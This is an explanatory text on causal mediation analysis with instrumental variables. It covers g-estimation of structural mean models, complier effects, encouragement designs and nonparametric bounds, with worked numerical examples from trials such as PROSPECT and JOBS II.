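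An analyst who already trusts an instrument Z for the mediator can use it to check the ordinary regression. In *Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024), Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs derive the condition that Z is independent of the outcome given the treatment, the mediator and the covariates, which may include covariates measured after treatment. In the numerical example with the third coin, if a patient with heads and a patient with tails have the same R, X and M, then U + e is 1 lower for the patient with heads. On average, half of that difference is in U, so the patient with heads has an outcome 1.5 lower. A large sample would reveal the confounding, assuming the coin has no effect of its own on the outcome.

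## Structural mean models and g-estimation

A structural mean model is an equation for only the effects of treatment, whereas two-stage least squares fits an equation for the whole outcome, including how it would depend on the covariates without treatment. James Robins introduced structural mean models in 1989 (Hernán and Robins, 2006, *Instruments for Causal Inference*) and developed them in a 1994 paper on trials in which some people do not follow their assigned treatment.

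In the vitamin A trial, let Z be the village's assignment, M a person's actual use of the supplement, and Y(0) the outcome that person would have had without it. The model is

E[Y − Y(0) | M, Z] = ψM

ψ is the average outcome of people who took the supplement minus the average the same people would have had without it. The model places no restriction on Y(0), so takers may be healthier than non-takers to any degree. With the invented death rates used earlier, ψ is −2.5 per 1,000. Taking the supplement away from the 80% who used it would add 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 deaths per 1,000 in the assigned villages. Mortality there would then equal mortality in the other villages, as it should if assignment was random and affected mortality only through the supplement.

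These models belong to a family of models for sequences of treatments. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, give the example of dialysis patients who receive a drug for anaemia. Doctors set each dose by a blood count that earlier doses have changed. A mediator can be modelled as a second treatment that patients and doctors choose after the first. Robins and Sander Greenland used this idea in 1994 to estimate direct effects on survival, and Ten Have, Joffe and colleagues (2005), in *Causal Mediation Analyses with Structural Mean Models*, extended it to continuous outcomes such as depression scores.

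### The model for mediation

With a treatment and a mediator, the reference point is Y(0, 0), the outcome with both at zero. The simplest model is

E[Y − Y(0, 0) | R, M, X] = δR + θM

In PROSPECT, the model groups patients by whether they had the specialist, whether they took antidepressants, and their baseline characteristics. Under the model, the average depression score in each group differs from what it would have been with neither the specialist nor the drug. The difference is δ + θ for patients who had both, θ for those who had only the drug, and δ for those who had only the specialist.

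The model has no equation for Y(0, 0), so other illnesses may confound antidepressant use and depression to any degree. The analyst also doesn't have to choose a distribution for the outcome.

### How g-estimation works

G-estimation is Robins's method for finding δ and θ. It uses the fact that randomisation guarantees the same average baseline outcome, Y(0, 0), in treated and untreated patients with the same covariates.

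1. Choose candidate values for δ and θ, and subtract the effects they imply from each patient's outcome. The remainder is H = Y − δR − θM.
2. Within each covariate group, compare the average of H between treated and untreated patients.
3. Keep the candidate values for which the two averages are equal in every group.

At the true parameter values, the average of H among patients with the same R and X equals their average baseline outcome, which cannot depend on R. Other values remove too little or too much of the treatment's effect from H.

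In the numerical example, treatment raises Y by 2 and M by 0.5 when X = 0, and raises Y by 4 and M by 1.5 when X = 1. The difference in average H between treated and untreated patients is therefore 2 − δ − 0.5θ in the first group and 4 − δ − 1.5θ in the second:

| Candidate values | Difference when X = 0 | Difference when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0, θ = 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| δ = −0.5, θ = 3.5 (ordinary regression) | 0.75 | −0.75 |
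| δ = 1, θ = 2 (true values) | 0 | 0 |

All three candidates give a difference of zero on average over the two groups, but only the true values give zero in both.

At the true values of δ and θ, the remainder H is 3U plus noise. H is still related to M because ill health U raises both, and g-estimation permits this. Ordinary regression chooses δ and θ to make H unrelated to M within groups, which gives the wrong values when M is confounded.

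### Weighting the groups

With many covariates, or continuous ones, there are too few patients in each group to compare averages directly. Ten Have and colleagues solve two equations over the whole sample instead:

Σ (Rᵢ − q) {Hᵢ − b(Xᵢ)} = 0

Σ (Rᵢ − q) s(Xᵢ) {Hᵢ − b(Xᵢ)} = 0

Here q is the probability of being assigned to treatment and b(X) is a working model of the average baseline outcome. The weight s(X), which they call the mediation score, is the treatment's average effect on the mediator among patients with covariates X:

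s(X) = E[M | R = 1, X] − E[M | R = 0, X]

The second equation gives more weight to patients whose mediator the treatment changes a lot, since they carry more information about θ.

A wrong b(X) does not bias the estimates in a large sample, because its error for patients with a given X is multiplied by R − q, which averages zero among them. A wrong s(X) does not bias them either, because at the true values H is unrelated to treatment under any weighting of the covariate groups. Both mistakes do make the estimates less precise. Zheng and Zhou, in *Causal Mediation Analysis in multi-level non-randomized exposure and multi-component mediator case*, derive the weights that give the most precise estimates. For this model they are 1 and s(X), each divided by the variance of the error if that variance changes with X.

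In the numerical example q is 1/2 and s(X) is 0.5 or 1.5. The first equation becomes

(2 − δ − 0.5θ) + (4 − δ − 1.5θ) = 0, or δ + θ = 3

This is the single equation that a trial provides when the analyst ignores X. The second equation is

0.5 × (2 − δ − 0.5θ) + 1.5 × (4 − δ − 1.5θ) = 0, or 2δ + 2.5θ = 7

Substituting δ = 3 − θ gives 6 + 0.5θ = 7, so θ = 2 and δ = 1.

If the treatment changed M equally in every group, s(X) would be constant and the second equation would be a multiple of the first. Ten Have and colleagues simulated this case with data resembling two depression trials. The estimates of the mediator's effect became severely biased. The estimates of the direct effect still had little bias, but they varied much more.

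Outside randomised trials, the analyst must estimate q from the covariates. The effect estimates are then "doubly robust", meaning that they approach the true values in large samples if either the model for q or the model b(X) is correct. *Robust Estimation and Model Selection for the Controlled Directed Effect* (Orihara, Imori and colleagues, 2024) proposes an estimator with this property for use when separate instruments act directly on the mediator.

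### Why two-stage least squares gives the same answer

Two-stage least squares sets δ, θ and a linear baseline α + βX so that the error Y − α − βX − δR − θM is uncorrelated with R, X and the predicted mediator. In the example, the predicted mediator is 0.5R + RX, so the error must be uncorrelated with R, X and RX.

G-estimation imposes the same conditions if b(X) is also α + βX, fitted by regressing H on X. That regression gives the error a mean of zero and makes it uncorrelated with X. The first g-estimation equation then makes the error uncorrelated with R, and the second makes it uncorrelated with R × s(X), which is again 0.5R + RX. The two methods therefore give the same estimates in any sample, as long as b(X) and s(X) are both linear in X. With other choices, the estimates differ by chance but approach the same values in a large sample.

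Dunn and Bentall found this agreement for mediation, and Vansteelandt and Joffe describe two-stage least squares as a special case of g-estimation. For a linear model, two-stage least squares is easier to use because any statistics package includes it, while g-estimation usually needs special code. G-estimation is useful mainly because it extends to outcomes for which a linear model is unsuitable.

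### Rank preservation and the weaker mean model

Ten Have, Joffe and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Mediation Analyses with Rank Preserving Models*, the published successor to the 2005 working paper, use a stronger model, in which the effects are the same for every individual:

Yᵢ(r, m) = Yᵢ(0, 0) + δr + θm

Rank preservation is named for the order of patients' outcomes, which stays the same when equal effects are removed. For example, suppose two patients both had the treatment and a mediator value of 1, with outcomes 6 and 5. If the treatment's effect δ is 1 and the mediator's effect θ is 2 for both, their baseline outcomes are 3 and 2, so their order is unchanged. If the treatment's effect is still 1 but the mediator's effect is 3 for the first patient and 1 for the second, their baseline outcomes are 2 and 3, and the order is reversed. Vansteelandt and Joffe consider rank preservation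 seldom plausible, since it implies that patients with the same treatment, covariates and outcome all respond identically.

G-estimation does not need rank preservation. In both versions of the example, the two baseline outcomes average 2.5, and the estimating equations use only averages. Zheng and Zhou therefore replace rank preservation with a condition on the error term, the part of Y(r, m) that the covariates and effects do not explain. Among patients with the same observed treatment, mediator and covariates, the average error must be the same for every r and m. Patients may then respond differently, as long as strong responders are not concentrated in particular groups. Zheng and Zhou's model also allows several treatment levels and several mediators. One application is a trial of depression care with 1,801 patients, where the mediators are antidepressants, a course of problem-solving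 therapy, and the combination.

### The no-effect-modification condition

Even the mean model restricts how effects vary. For a single variable M with values 0 and 1 and an instrument Z, Hernán and Robins state the restriction as two equations:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | M = 1, Z = 1] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | M = 1, Z = 0]

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | M = 0, Z = 1] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | M = 0, Z = 0]

The first assumption requires the average effect among people who took the drug to be the same at every value of the instrument. If it holds and the instrument is valid, the Wald ratio equals that average effect. The second assumption requires the same among people who did not take the drug. If both assumptions hold for a valid instrument, the Wald ratio equals the average effect in the whole population.

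Hernán and Robins call an identical effect for everyone biologically implausible for continuous outcomes and logically impossible for binary ones, unless the effect is zero for everyone. A treatment can change a 0-or-1 outcome only by −1, 0 or 1, so if it raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, it must have helped some patients and not others. The two equations are a weaker assumption than an identical effect, but they generally won't hold if an unmeasured confounder also changes the size of the effect.

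In an invented example, half of the patients have a second illness. An antidepressant lowers depression scores by 6 points in these patients and by 2 points in the others. The instrument is a randomly assigned letter that encourages treatment. The letter doubles the share who take the drug in both groups, from 20% to 40% of patients with the second illness and from 40% to 80% of the others.

| Average reduction in score if taken | No letter | Letter |
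|---|---|---|
| Patients who take the drug | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Patients who do not | 4.3 | 5.0 |

The first equation holds because the letter doubles use in both kinds of patient, so the mix of patients among takers stays the same. The second fails because the patients who still refuse the drug after a letter are more often those with the second illness. The letter lowers the average score by 1 point and raises use by 0.3, so the Wald ratio is a reduction of 3.3 points. This is the correct average effect among takers, but the average effect over all patients is a reduction of 4 points. Hernán and Robins prove that the instrument cannot multiply both the share of takers and the share of non-takers by factors that are the same at every level of the confounder. So if the confounder also changes the effect, there is no general reason to expect both equations to hold.

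The analyst cannot test homogeneity with the data, because a trial with a two-valued instrument and treatment supplies only one equation, which the analyst has already used to estimate the effect. In a note on the paper, Hernán lists homogeneity as one of two possible fourth conditions for an instrument. The other, monotonicity, lets the analyst estimate the effect for "compliers", the people who take the treatment only because of the instrument. *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* (2010) compared the common instrumental variable methods numerically and found that all of them have trouble when unobserved confounders modify the effect. Since nobody can rule this out, it recommends a sensitivity analysis every time.

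For mediation, the 2005 working paper states the condition for both effects. For every r and m, and in every group defined by the observed R, M and X,

E[Y(r, 1) − Y(r, 0) | R, M, X] = θ

E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | R, M, X] = δ

The treatment and mediator must not interact, meaning that the mediator's effect does not depend on the treatment and the direct effect does not depend on the mediator. Each effect must also have the same average across patients with different observed mediator values or covariates. This second condition fails if, for example, an illness makes antidepressants more useful and also discourages people from taking them. Ten Have and colleagues describe their interaction assumptions as currently untestable.

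G-estimation can tolerate some violations because it compares averages over everyone with the same R and X. For example, the direct effect can be larger in patients with a high mediator value, as long as it averages δ at every X. Small's conditions therefore don't restrict how the direct effect relates to the mediator.

### Multiplicative models for counts and rare events

When the outcome is a count, such as days of illness, effects that multiply the outcome are often more natural than effects that add to it. The multiplicative model is

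E[Y | R, M, X] = E[Y(0, 0) | R, M, X] × exp(δR + θM)

G-estimation works as before, except that step 1 divides out the effects instead of subtracting them, giving H = Y × exp(−δR − θM). A multiplicative model also handles a rare binary outcome. It is harder to apply to a common one because probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a treatment that triples a risk of 1% cannot also triple a risk of 40%.

The choice of scale can change the answer even when two models fit the data equally well. Suppose a trial offers a hygiene course to a random half of families. Half of the families offered the course attend, and the families not offered it cannot attend. Families without the offer average 10 days of illness a year. Families with the offer average 8 days, with an average of 4 among those that attended and 12 among those that did not.

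Random assignment implies that the offered families would also have averaged 10 days of illness without the course. Those that stayed away averaged 12, so those that attended would have averaged 8 without it. The course saved them an average of 4 days, or half of their illness. An analyst predicting the average effect on all families would get a saving of 4 days from an additive model and 5 days, half of the 10-day average, from a multiplicative one. Hernán and Robins show that the two models place the same single restriction on the observed data, so an analyst could not use a larger trial to determine which is correct.

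### Why the logistic model needs an extra model

Effects on common binary outcomes are usually modeled on the scale of the odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event. A logistic structural mean model assumes that treatment R and mediator M multiply the odds by exp(δR + θM), which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

The first step of g-estimation no longer works patient by patient, because dividing out an odds ratio requires a probability and each patient either recovered or did not. For example, if 80% of a group recovered, the odds of recovery are 4. If the treatment doubled the odds, they would have been 2 without it, which is a recovery rate of 67%. The analyst therefore needs a second model to predict the probability of recovery given R, M and X, and computes H from its predictions.

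Vansteelandt and Joffe note that the extra outcome model can contradict the structural model, because there may be no parameter values at which both models and the instrument's conditions hold. One remedy is to leave the instrument's role in the outcome model completely flexible. Another is to model how the treatment received depends on the instrument and covariates. Even without unmeasured confounding of the treatment, they know of no well-behaved estimator for the logistic model that requires only a correct treatment model, although such estimators exist for the linear and multiplicative models.

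### Counts with many zeros

Guo, Small and colleagues (2016), in *Mediation Analysis for Count and Zero-Inflated Count Data Without Sequential Ignorability*, developed a multiplicative method for a dental trial in which more than 60% of children had no new untreated lesions. The mediator was whether caregivers made sure that the child brushed at bedtime. In the present letters, with U for the unmeasured confounder, the model is

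E[Y(r, m) | X, U] = exp(β₀ + δr + θm + βX + γU)

The instrument is again RX. Guo and colleagues assume that U is independent of X, that treatment is random, and that RX affects the outcome only through the mediator. They scale exp(γU) to average 1. At the true values, the ratio

Y / exp(β₀ + δR + θM + βX)

then averages 1 for every combination of R and X. Requiring the ratio minus 1 to average zero after multiplication by 1, R, X and RX gives four equations for the four unknowns β₀, δ, θ and β.

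Comparing Y × exp(−θM) with exp(β₀ + δR + βX) gives a second set of four equations. Eight equations in four unknowns usually have no exact solution, so Guo and colleagues use empirical likelihood. This method weights each patient so that the weighted equations hold exactly, and chooses the parameter values that keep the weights as close to equal as possible. It works whether the counts follow a Poisson distribution or one with many more zeros.

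In two-stage residual inclusion, a common alternative, the analyst predicts the mediator from the treatment, covariates and instrument, then adds the prediction error to the outcome model as a stand-in for U. This works for a count outcome if the mediator is continuous and normally distributed. With a yes-or-no mediator, the prediction error no longer captures the confounding properly. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, the bias in θ could exceed 25% for ordinary counts and 100% for counts with excess zeros. Their own method had a small bias that shrank as the sample grew.

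Their sensitivity analysis works like Small's. They suppose that RX also directly multiplies the outcome by exp(ηRX), and they divide the outcome by this factor before estimating.

### When the estimates are natural effects

A structural mean model describes what would happen if someone set the treatment and mediator to given values, so its parameters are controlled effects. In the basic model, δ is the controlled direct effect with the mediator at zero. Vansteelandt and Joffe warn that δ can be zero even when there is a direct effect at other mediator values. Pearl's imaginary patient, for whom the drug works only with aspirin, is an example. An analyst can let the direct effect vary with the mediator by adding a term κRM, which makes the controlled direct effect δ + κm, but estimating this third unknown, κ, requires a third equation.

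Natural effects also depend on the average of Y(1, M(0)), which a mean model for observed groups does not determine. Adding the assumption that each patient's direct effect is the same at every mediator value, as it is in Small's model, is enough to determine it. The natural direct effect is then δ, and the natural indirect effect is the total effect minus δ. In the linear model, this difference is θ × E[M(1) − M(0)].

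In Guo and colleagues' multiplicative model, the natural and controlled direct effects are likewise the same ratio, exp(δ). With a continuous mediator whose mean is linear in the treatment, the natural indirect effect is also a simple ratio, exp(θ × the treatment's effect on M). With a yes-or-no mediator it depends on U. Suppose the mediator halves the outcome, so that exp(θ) = 0.5. If treatment raises the chance of the mediator from 20% to 60% at one level of U, the indirect ratio there is

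(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.78

If the chance rises from 50% to 90% at another level, the ratio is 0.73, although the increase is still 40 percentage points. Guo and colleagues conclude that the data do not identify this ratio without further assumptions, because U is unobserved.

The natural indirect ratio can be obtained for population averages, even though the ratio at each level of U remains unknown. The direct effect multiplies every patient's expected outcome by the same exp(δ), so the average of Y(1, M(0)) is exp(δ) times the average outcome in the untreated arm. Dividing the total effect ratio by exp(δ) therefore gives the natural indirect ratio.

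## What instruments recover when effects vary between units

When a unit of the mediator is worth more in one group of patients than in the other, the instrument RX can overstate its effect in both, as the earlier failure of IV-A2 showed. In the numerical example, suppose that each unit of M adds 2 to Y when X = 0 and 2.4 when X = 1, with everything else unchanged. Treatment then raises Y by 2 when X = 0 and by 4.6 when X = 1, and RX gives a mediator effect of

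(4.6 − 2) / (1.5 − 0.5) = 2.6

and a direct effect of 2 − 0.5 × 2.6 = 0.7. No patient has either of these effects.

The estimate can fall outside the range of true effects because it gives the group with X = 0 a negative weight. The direct effect cancels in the subtraction, which leaves 1.5 × 2.4 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.6. A larger mediator effect in the group with X = 0 lowers the estimate. If that effect were 5 instead of 2, the estimate would be 1.1, below the true effect in both groups.

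A separate random instrument avoids the negative weight. Let a third coin raise M by 1 in every patient. Its Wald ratio is 2.2, the correct average of 2 and 2.4. Treatment raises M by 1 on average, so the analyst reports an indirect effect of 2.2. The true indirect effects are 1 and 3.6, which average 2.3. The estimate is too low because treatment raises M most in the patients for whom M matters most. If θᵢ is the mediator's effect in patient i and γᵢ is the treatment's effect on that patient's mediator, then

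E[θᵢγᵢ] = E[θᵢ] × E[γᵢ] + Cov(θᵢ, γᵢ)

and in the example 2.3 = 2.2 × 1 + 0.1. Fu notes that multiplying the two averages gives a biased answer unless the covariance is zero. Here the analyst could compute a Wald ratio separately for each value of X, but that is impossible when the trait that changes the effects is not on record.

### Monotonicity

Kim proves that a separate instrument gives correct estimates when effects are constant. Kim also examines the case where treatment, mediator and instrument are all yes-or-no variables, without assuming constant effects. In that case, the analyst needs to know in which direction the treatment and the instrument move people.

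For a single patient, the pure indirect effect is

{Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)} × {M(1) − M(0)}

If the mediator is taking a drug, M(1) − M(0) is 1 for patients who take it only when treated, −1 for patients who take it only when untreated, and 0 for the rest. The treatment's average indirect effect through the drug can therefore be zero even if the drug helps everyone, because the treatment may make some patients start taking it and others stop. Kim concludes that the indirect effect has no causal interpretation in this case. That seems too strong, since zero correctly measures how much the treatment changes the average outcome through the drug, even though it doesn't show that the drug has no effect.

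The instrumental variable estimate can mislead in the same way. In an example Kim takes from Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, the instrument switches the mediator on in two thirds of people, for whom the mediator's effect is α, and off in the other third, for whom it is 2α. The numerator of the Wald ratio is (2/3)α − (1/3)2α = 0, so the estimated indirect effect is zero, although the mediator has a positive effect on everyone and the true indirect effect could have either sign.

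Two monotonicity conditions rule out these cancellations. Let M(r, z) be the mediator under treatment r and instrument value z. For every person,

M(1, z) ≥ M(0, z) for z = 0 and 1

M(r, 1) ≥ M(r, 0) for r = 0 and 1

Even if neither the treatment nor the instrument stops anyone from taking the drug, the estimate may differ from the effect it is meant to measure, because the instrument and the treatment may lead different people to take the drug.

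Suppose a specialist gets 30% of patients to take an antidepressant they would otherwise refuse, and the drug lowers their depression scores by 6 points. A randomly assigned letter persuades a different 20% of patients to take it, and their scores fall by 2 points. Neither the specialist nor the letter makes anyone refuse the drug. The specialist's true indirect effect is a reduction of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points. The letter's Wald ratio is a reduction of 2 points, so the analyst reports an indirect effect of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points and wrongly attributes the other 1.2 points to the direct effect. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error. Kim recommends checking how much effects differ between groups and running a sensitivity analysis.

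### Compliers

When effects vary, an instrument is informative only about people who respond to it. Frölich and Huber (2014), in *Direct and Indirect Treatment Effects*, follow a standard division of people into four types, according to how their treatment depends on their assignment:

- Compliers take the treatment only if assigned to it.
- Always-takers take it either way.
- Never-takers refuse it either way.
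- Defiers take it only if not assigned to it.

Assignment doesn't change the treatment of always-takers or never-takers, so under the exclusion restriction it doesn't change their outcomes either. If there are no defiers, only compliers contribute to the numerator of the Wald ratio, and the denominator is their share of the population. The ratio is then the average effect among compliers, however much effects vary. In the vitamin A trial, nobody outside the assigned villages got the supplement, so the compliers are the 80% who would take it when offered.

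This also explains the Wald ratio of 3.3 points in the earlier example of a letter that doubles antidepressant use. If the letter discouraged nobody from taking antidepressants, the ratio is the average benefit among the compliers, with no condition on effect modification. A third of the compliers have the second illness and benefit by 6 points, while the others benefit by 2, so the average is (6 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 3.3 points. But this average describes only 30% of the patients, and the analyst cannot tell which ones.

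In mediation studies, people may comply with an assignment to treatment, with encouragement to change the mediator, or with both. Each design below estimates effects for a different group of people.

### Two independent instruments

Frölich and Huber estimate the natural direct and indirect effects among people who comply with their treatment assignment. If everyone complies, the estimates describe the whole population. The method needs one instrument for the treatment and another, usually continuous, for the mediator. They propose, for example, using it to study how a mother's education affects her baby's birth weight, with smoking as the mediator. Changes in compulsory schooling would be the instrument for education, and cigarette taxes would be the instrument for smoking.

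For a continuous mediator M, the method assumes that M depends only on the treatment, the instrument, the covariates and a single unmeasured quantity V, which may be an index of several causes. It also assumes that M always rises with V. Among compliers with the same treatment, instrument value and covariates, a person's rank in M is then also their rank in V. Comparing people with the same V removes the confounding, because the remaining variation in M comes from the treatment and the instrument.

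The numerical example shows how this gives the missing outcome Y(1, M(0)). Add a continuous random instrument Z, so that

M = 0.5R + RX + Z + V, where V = U + e

If an untreated patient and a treated patient both have X = 1 and the same V, but the treated patient's Z is 1.5 lower, the lower Z cancels the effect of treatment on M, so both have the same M. They also have the same expected U because they have the same V. The average difference in Y between such patients is therefore 1, the direct effect. To estimate the average of Y(1, M(0)), the analyst weights treated patients so that, at each rank, their mediator values have the same distribution as those of untreated patients.

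This method works even if the mediator's effect varies with the treatment, the covariates or unmeasured traits, but it requires that any two people with the same covariates keep the same order in M at every value of the treatment and instrument. This is rank preservation again, now for the mediator instead of the outcome. The assumption fails if one of two women with the same covariates smokes more than the other before a tax rise and less afterwards. The instrument must also vary enough to offset the treatment's effect on M, which a binary instrument such as a coin flip generally cannot do.

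A yes-or-no mediator has no ranks to compare. Frölich and Huber assume in that case that people have the mediator when an index of treatment, instrument and V passes a threshold. In the simplest version,

M = 1 if αR + βZ + V ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Treatment then has the same effect on the mediator as α/β extra units of Z. If α/β is 3, a treated person with Z = 2 has the same mediator value as an untreated person with the same V and Z = 5. The analyst gives a treated person with Z = z the weight f(z + α/β) / f(z), where f is the density of Z among compliers. The weighted average outcome of treated compliers estimates the average of Y(1, M(0)).

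### One instrument, or two related ones

Frölich and Huber's estimates of natural effects require the two instruments to be independent of each other, given the covariates. Rudolph, Williams and Díaz (2021), in *Causal mediation with instrumental variables*, think such independence is rare in practice. Frölich and Huber suggest replacing a continuous instrument with its rank among people with the same assignment and covariates, because that rank is independent of assignment by construction. This remedy is not available for a yes-or-no instrument, the case Rudolph and colleagues consider.

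The motivating study is Moving to Opportunity, which randomly offered families in public housing a voucher to rent privately. Depending on the city, 18% to 32% of the families who received a voucher did not use it to move. The treatment is moving with the voucher, the mediator is neighbourhood poverty, and the outcome is whether a child develops a mood disorder in adolescence.

The method estimates interventional effects, which set each person's mediator to a random draw from the values of people with the same covariates under a particular treatment. Natural effects instead use the person's own mediator value under that treatment.

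An example adapted from Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, shows how natural and interventional indirect effects can differ. A pill makes half of all patients start taking aspirin and makes the other half stop. With the pill, the starters recover only if they take aspirin and the stoppers only if they don't. Without the pill, these conditions are reversed. The natural indirect effect with the pill is 1, because every patient given the pill recovers, but none would if the pill left their aspirin use unchanged. The interventional indirect effect is 0, because the share of patients taking aspirin is one half with or without the pill, so the random draw has the same distribution. The interventional effect is the right one for an analyst who wants to know the result of shifting the mediator's distribution, but it could badly mislead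 one who wants to know how a treatment worked in individuals.

Rudolph and colleagues use the voucher offer as their only instrument to estimate interventional effects for families who would move if offered the voucher but not otherwise. They divide the effects of the offer by its effect on moving, much as in a Wald ratio. This accounts for families who did not use the voucher and allows for unmeasured common causes of moving and mental health. It still requires that nothing unmeasured confounds neighbourhood poverty and mental health, and such confounding is the central problem of mediation.

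A second instrument, for the mediator, removes that requirement. It may depend on the voucher offer and on whether the family moved. The estimates then describe "double compliers", who respond to both instruments. To estimate the indirect effect, Rudolph and colleagues assume that there are no defiers and that anyone who complies with one instrument also complies with the other. The second assumption is demanding, since there is little reason to expect that the families whom a voucher persuades to move are exactly those whose neighbourhood the other instrument would change. The data can sometimes refute it, for example when the two instruments have different shares of compliers. Estimating the direct effect alone requires only the usual no-defiers condition for the voucher.

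### One instrument and a restriction on the confounding

*Instrumental Variables and Causal Mechanisms* (Dippel, Gold and colleagues, 2017) uses a single instrument for the treatment, even though both treatment and mediator may be confounded. It studies how imports from low-wage countries affect labour markets and voting. As Fu describes the paper's assumption, the unmeasured causes shared by treatment and mediator must be independent of those shared by mediator and outcome. Under this assumption, local economic conditions, for example, can affect both imports and jobs, but they can affect votes only through jobs.

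Under this assumption, the instrument for imports is also an instrument for jobs. Among regions with equal imports, a region that the instrument pushed towards higher imports must have local conditions that pushed imports down. Its local conditions therefore differ from those of the other regions, and so do its jobs. If local conditions affect votes only through jobs, comparing these regions gives the effect of jobs on votes. The analyst can estimate this effect with two-stage least squares, including the treatment (imports) in both stages.

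The method fails in a trial with perfect compliance, because the treatment and the instrument are then the same variable and the instrument does not vary among patients with the same treatment. More generally, the treatment and mediator must share an unmeasured cause, or the instrument would not help predict the mediator once the treatment is known. Dippel, Ferrara and Heblich's *IVMEDIATE* provides software that estimates the total, direct and indirect effects in this linear model. The estimates describe the whole population if the effects are the same for everyone, but when effects vary, the covariance between θᵢ and γᵢ can bias the estimated indirect effect here too.

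### Variation across many groups

Fu's method plots each group's total effect against the treatment's effect on the mediator in that group, and estimates an average indirect effect over a population of groups. Each group's slope is its average indirect effect divided by the treatment's average effect on its mediator. This ratio already includes any covariance between θᵢ and γᵢ within the group, so the method allows people in the same group to respond differently.

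For differences between groups, Fu requires the condition on direct effects and also requires the ratio to be independent of the treatment's effect on the mediator. The altered numerical example violates the second condition, because the ratio is 2 where treatment raises M by 0.5 and 2.4 where it raises M by 1.5.

Fu's remedy is to let the ratio change with the effect on the mediator. Add a third group to the example in which treatment raises M by 2.5 and each unit of M adds 2.8 to Y. The total effects are now 2, 4.6 and 8. They lie on the curve

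total effect = 1 + 1.8γ + 0.4γ²

where γ is the treatment's effect on M in the group. Reading the ratio as 1.8 + 0.4γ gives the correct 2, 2.4 and 2.8, and the constant gives the correct direct effect of 1. But the same curve would arise if each unit of M added 1.8 in every group and the direct effect were 1 + 0.4γ². The average indirect effect over three equal groups is about 3.9 on the first reading and 2.7 on the second. The remedy therefore works only if the direct effect really is unrelated to γ.

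That condition is at particular risk when researchers create the groups by varying the dose. Sending people three letters urging them to vote, instead of one, will probably strengthen both the direct effect and the effect through the mediator. Fu considers the condition plausible for a letter that appeals only to civic duty, when the mediator is the sense of duty or social pressure to vote. If the letter also informs people that the election is close, a higher dose would increase the direct effect too.

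### Encouraging people to change the mediator

Randomising the mediator itself does not identify the indirect effect without further assumptions. In the aspirin example, an experimenter who assigned both the pill and aspirin at random would find that aspirin has no average effect, with or without the pill, and so would calculate an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1. Imai and colleagues show that combining such an experiment with one that randomises only the treatment gives the correct indirect effect if treatment and mediator do not interact in any individual. The aspirin example shows that an absence of interaction on average is not enough.

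Experimenters often cannot set the mediator directly. One experiment gave people a news story about immigration, and the treated group's version featured a Latino immigrant and had a negative tone. The proposed mediator was anxiety, and the outcome was opposition to immigration. An experimenter cannot assign anxiety, but could ask people to write about an event that made them anxious.

The parallel encouragement design uses such tasks. Some people receive only the treatment or control story, while others also receive a random push towards or away from the mediator. The design assumes that the push affects the outcome only through the mediator and never moves anyone's mediator opposite to the intended direction. The writing task could violate the first assumption because participants might take it as a hint that immigration is dangerous, and the second because writing about a fear can relieve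 it.

The design describes the indirect effect among people whose anxiety at least one of the pushes would change. It gives a range instead of a single number, because nobody observes what these people's anxiety would have been with the other story. Imai and colleagues calculated such ranges for a simulated population that matched the results of the immigration experiment:

| Design | Range for the indirect effect, treatment on | True value |
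|---|---|---|
| Randomise the story only | −0.175 to 0.825 | 0.301 |
| Also set anxiety directly in a parallel experiment | 0.090 to 0.693 | 0.301 |
| Parallel encouragement, everyone | 0.026 to 0.718 | 0.301 |
| Parallel encouragement, compliers | 0.089 to 0.686 | 0.392 |

The encouragement was enough to show that the effect was positive, but not whether it was trivial or very large. None of the designs could determine the sign of the pure indirect effect, whose true value was close to zero.

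A crossover version gives a single number. Each person first receives one treatment, and the experimenter records the mediator. Each person then receives the other treatment, and the experimenter encourages a random subset to keep the mediator at its earlier value. This design estimates the average indirect effect among "pliable" people, whose mediator would change with the treatment but stays at its earlier value if they are encouraged. People whose mediator the treatment never alters have no indirect effect, so the design misses only the indirect effects of people whose mediator changes despite the encouragement. It also assumes that the first treatment has no effect in the second period, which is more plausible for survey questions asked two weeks apart than for a course of therapy.

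### Bounds without a single answer

An analyst who rejects all of these assumptions can still use the data to put bounds on the effects. In the immigration experiment, 82.4% of the treated group opposed immigration. If the same people had kept their untreated level of anxiety, the share could have been anything from 0% to 100%. The indirect effect with treatment on is therefore between −0.176 and 0.824, which matches the first row of the table apart from rounding. With yes-or-no variables, the bounds from a trial that randomises only the treatment always include zero, because the mediator could have no effect and confounding could explain its whole association with the outcome.

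Computers can find such bounds by listing every possible type of person. With a yes-or-no treatment, mediator and outcome, each person has two potential mediator values and four potential outcomes, which makes 2⁶ = 64 types. The data give the share of people with each combination of mediator and outcome in each arm. A linear program then finds the largest and smallest indirect effects among all mixtures of types that match those shares.

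Liang and Wu (2025), in *Nonparametric Bounds in Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, extend this to trials in which people do not always follow their assignment, which raises the number of types to 256. Assignment is an instrument for the treatment, and there is no instrument for the mediator. They apply the bounds to 899 unemployed people in a trial called JOBS II. The trial invited 600 of them to workshops on looking for work, and 372 attended at least one session. The mediator is high confidence in one's ability to search for a job, and the outcome is employment. The table gives their bounds on the indirect effect with treatment on:

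| Added assumptions | Everyone | Compliers |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond a valid instrument and no defiers | −0.795 to 0.585 | −0.669 to 0.331 |
| Workshops never lower confidence | −0.228 to 0.228 | −0.126 to 0.126 |
| Confidence never harms employment | −0.373 to 0.292 | −0.231 to 0.228 |
| Both of these | 0 to 0.228 | 0 to 0.126 |
| Both, and workshops never directly harm employment | 0 to 0.144 | 0 to 0.077 |

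Without the added assumptions, the bounds are too wide to be useful. Assuming that workshops never lower confidence narrows them most. An indirect effect can occur only in people whose confidence changes, and if nobody's confidence falls, the average change shows how many people that is.

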